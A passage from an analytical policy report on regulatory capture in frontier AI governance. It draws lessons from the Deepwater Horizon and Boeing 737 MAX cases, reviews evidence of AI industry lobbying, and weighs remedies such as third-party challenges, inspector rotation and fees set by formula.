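The opposite argument is that developers have more reason to influence a regulator when its decisions are worth more to them. If a month's delay would cost a developer $500 million, as in the earlier example, the developer has good reason to win over an official who can impose one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case against a central AI regulator, and adds that other groups would lobby too. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may all want the regulator to protect them from AI.

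| Premise | Best objection | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that sets rules or refuses releases makes very valuable decisions | A statute is valuable too, so companies would lobby legislators instead | Total lobbying of legislature and agency, before and after the agency gains discretion |
| Large developers can influence those decisions more than anyone else | Their rivals and other industries will oppose them | How often the agency decides against the largest developers, and who asked it to |
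| Rules that large developers obtain will shut out rivals | Compliance costs little beside the cost of training a frontier model | Whether new developers reach the frontier as often under strict rules as under loose ones |

Developers can also lobby legislators, which limits what a state can gain by weakening its regulator. But legislators vote in public, whereas an agency makes many small decisions that attract little attention. Giving the agency discretion would therefore make capture easier even if it only moved lobbying into private meetings with officials, without increasing the total.

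Political influence does not always grow with a company's size. Stigler reported that America's oil import quotas in 1959 let the smallest refineries import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest could import 3.8 per cent. Small companies can be numerous, sympathetic and spread across many legislators' districts. Frontier AI has few small companies of that kind, so the example applies less to it.

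The claim about rivals depends on how a rule's costs compare with each developer's revenue. Suppose a rule costs every covered developer $50 million a year. That is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but more than 8 per cent for one earning $600 million, just above the revenue threshold in SB 53. Such a threshold exempts start-ups but still covers companies that have only recently begun to compete with the leaders.

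Such a rule may still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that rules can improve health or safety and still favour large companies. His examples are drug trials, which established firms can afford more easily, and the American bank reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the market. A regulator could adopt either rule in good faith, so harm to rivals is not by itself evidence of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Much stronger evidence would be that a leading developer had asked for a requirement because it already met it and knew that its rivals did not.

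### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling and could write binding rules, but the department often adopted standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group.

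The national commission that investigated the disaster criticised this arrangement in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report. A member of the industry told the commission that API's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. No meaningful federal rules covered cementing a well, testing the cement that keeps oil and gas from escaping, or a crucial pressure test of the finished well.

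API also resisted a rule requiring each operator to have a complete system for managing safety. MMS had pursued the rule since early in the previous decade, but the government didn't announce it until September 2010, almost 20 years after Britain adopted its safety case.

That delay nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test. The public had an interest in fewer accidents, policy stayed where the industry wanted it, and API deliberately worked to keep it there. But it is uncertain how much of the delay API caused. The missing rules on cement are weaker evidence of capture, because MMS may not have understood the danger. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report the commission's finding that MMS had too few people with the expertise to enforce its rules or assess the procedure under way at the well.

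Many people thought there was better evidence of capture in reports that MMS employees had accepted gifts from the industry and had sexual relationships with people who worked in it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulation, replied that most of this misconduct took place in the unit that collected revenue from oil companies, which worked in a different place from the safety regulators. He added that Congress had paid far more attention to the revenue than to the regulation. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan describes an agency that had to promote oil production, collect money from it and protect the environment. Such an agency might neglect safety because the politicians it answered to wanted oil and revenue, even if no company had captured it.

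*Changing Direction*, a law journal article, treats capture as one of the main problems at the Minerals Management Service (MMS), alongside inadequate funding and penalties. It cites an inspector general who found that MMS relied on companies to judge which safeguards belonged in its rules because the companies understood the technology better. This finding shows that MMS depended on the companies, and such dependence can lead to capture but can also exist without it.

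The case supports the view that industry-written rules tend to be weak, but it does not show that company authorship is always the cause. In Britain, the operator also writes its own safety case, but the regulator can refuse it. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. However, a low injury rate does not prove that a regulator can prevent catastrophes. BP had greatly reduced its injury rate before the disaster while neglecting the hazards that cause explosions.

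In *Improvements to Offshore Safety Report*, the American Petroleum Institute (API) replies that it develops standards in an open process and that regulators cite them more than any other oil industry standards. It has published over 250 new or revised standards for exploration and production since 2010. But when the Trump administration relaxed the offshore rules in 2019, the final text included an API document that was not in the draft released for public comment, according to the watchdog group POGO. The document would let companies keep drilling in some situations where they would otherwise have to stop.

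### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Deepwater Horizon commission cited aviation as an example to follow, praising the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for letting engineers employed by manufacturers such as Boeing approve technical data on the agency's behalf. Seven years after the commission reported, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

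The FAA had full power to refuse the aircraft a certificate. But since 2009 Boeing itself had managed the employees who checked its designs for the FAA, and the agency delegated much of the work on MCAS to them. Several official inquiries examined what went wrong:

- An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA.
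- A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures, and recommended keeping delegation.
- The majority staff of the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information. They also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers on other safety questions.

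In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A company that deceives a regulator has not captured it, because the officials might have acted properly if they had known the truth. The FAA managers who overruled their engineers are better evidence of capture, since they had the facts and sided with the company. But a few such decisions do not prove a pattern, and managers sometimes have good reasons to disagree with engineers.

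Delegation also had a financial explanation. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation. Cost and lobbying may both have influenced Congress, and the inquiries did not establish which mattered more.

The Boeing case supports only part of the argument against discretion. Boeing had a strong interest in the FAA's decisions, but the inquiries did not find that the agency had used its power to keep out Boeing's rivals. The main failure was that officials relied on judgements made inside the company, which is also the main worry about registration. An AI regulator with the legal power to refuse a model could fail in the same way if it employed too few people to question a developer's tests.

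### Influence on AI policy

Research on AI has so far documented influence better than capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank members, mostly in the United States. None then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each of the most common channels of industry influence as important.

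| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy. Most also worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that would exclude competitors. Only three interviews covered competition, and in two of them the expert played down the danger of competitors being excluded. One said that regulatory barriers mattered little when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other said developers weren't yet seeking barriers because they had not succeeded commercially, a reason that no longer holds.

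These counts measure what a small group of experts thought was important. They do not show that a company changed a particular rule, and people at the companies might have described the same contacts as useful advice. The interviews also took place before California or New York had passed a law on safety frameworks.

In one finding directly relevant to registration, an executive at a US think tank said that companies' voluntary practices, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this need not be harmful. Legislators have since built their laws around such frameworks, perhaps because the format suited the companies or because it was the best idea available.

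Experts interviewed also worried about officials moving to jobs in the industry. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. He co-founded the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

A 2026 study of news coverage of global AI events found 27 patterns of "corporate capture", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by the same research team, gives examples such as officials owning shares in companies they regulate and donations to political parties. Carpenter and Moss would say that most of this shows opportunity or motive, but it still helps investigators decide which decisions to examine.

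Companies and their backers have lobbied openly over framework and audit bills, and have taken different positions. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The change favoured developers, but proving capture would also require evidence that developers caused it and that the audits would have been worth their cost.

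People and companies in the AI industry also put money into the dispute. The political fund Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

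New York is the best place to look for capture of a statute, because its legislature dropped the RAISE Act's original safety duty. Comparing the amendments with records of what companies asked Governor Hochul's office to change would show how far her complaint about vagueness explains the result. The records might also show that companies had pointed out a genuine fault.

### Remedies

The same safeguard can work well in one design and do little in the other.

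| Safeguard | Registration model | Substantive safety duty |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Explain why the registrar did not pursue a complaint | Explain each approval, refusal and exemption |
| Public comment | May embarrass a developer but cannot force a change | Can lead the regulator to change a rule |
| Third-party challenge | Covers missing content and unenforced promises | Can also test whether a decision met the legal standard |
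| Staff rotation | Fairly easy, since inspectors check a written text | Harder, since judging a model takes specialist knowledge |
| Fees set by law | Protect the budget for inspections | Also stop a developer threatening funds over a refusal |
| Limits on industry jobs | Affect a modest number of inspectors | May deter the scarce experts the regulator most needs |

If the regulator published its reasons, Carpenter and Moss's test would be easier to apply, because readers could see when policy changed and who had asked for the change. The 737 MAX case suggests that when a regulator's leaders overrule its technical staff, they should have to publish the staff's advice and their reasons for rejecting it, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

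In 2006 the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that American agencies changed their rules more in response to public comments from businesses than to those from others. This does not prove capture, because companies often have better evidence to offer. But an AI regulator would hear a narrow range of evidence unless it paid independent researchers to examine the companies' claims. It should also hold a second consultation before adding any substantial industry text to a final rule.

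Rights to challenge a decision are probably the most useful of these safeguards for a register with a floor. Australian unions have twice persuaded appeal benches to overturn approvals of weak agreements, at Coles and at Sublime Infrastructure. An AI law could let public-interest groups and affected workers argue before a tribunal that a registered framework fell below the floor. The law would need to set a short deadline for challenges and make those who bring hopeless cases pay legal costs, or rivals could use challenges to delay a developer's release. In the pure registration model, a challenger could not object that a promise was too weak. Tripartism would go further by giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information.

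Rotating inspectors can keep them from growing too close to one company. America's nuclear regulator, for example, normally moves the inspectors it stations at a power plant after seven years at most. Seven years is a long time in AI, but moving inspectors every few months would make the regulator depend even more on developers to explain their systems. Having inspectors work in pairs and replacing one member of each pair every year would preserve some knowledge.

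Fees matter most when companies can choose their regulator. Washington Mutual, the American savings bank that collapsed in 2008, had paid more than a tenth of its regulator's budget. Carpenter and Moss note that banks could change their legal form to get the least demanding regulator. If Congress set AI developers' fees by formula and gave them one regulator, developers couldn't use their fees or the threat of switching regulators as pressure. Congress would also have to keep developers out of negotiations over fees. American drug companies negotiate fees and drug-review deadlines with their regulator every five years, before Congress votes on the result.

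Limits on industry jobs are harder to set. Suppose a government engineer earning $250,000 a year could earn $1 million at a developer. A two-year ban on joining a developer would cost that engineer $1.5 million and would keep many good candidates from joining the regulator. A one-year ban on working for any company whose model or framework the engineer had judged would cost less and still cover the most obvious conflicts. The government could also pay specialists more, or compensate them during the ban.

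Companies could capture the statute before the regulator exists. Wei and colleagues recommend more disclosure, stronger ethics rules, better access for civil society, and technical expertise that does not depend on industry funding. A legislature could apply disclosure to its own work by publishing every amendment that a company proposes to an AI bill, with the company's name attached. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, describes regular audits of an agency's decisions against an agreed index of capture. This would require measures that both companies and their critics accept, and auditors who favour neither side.
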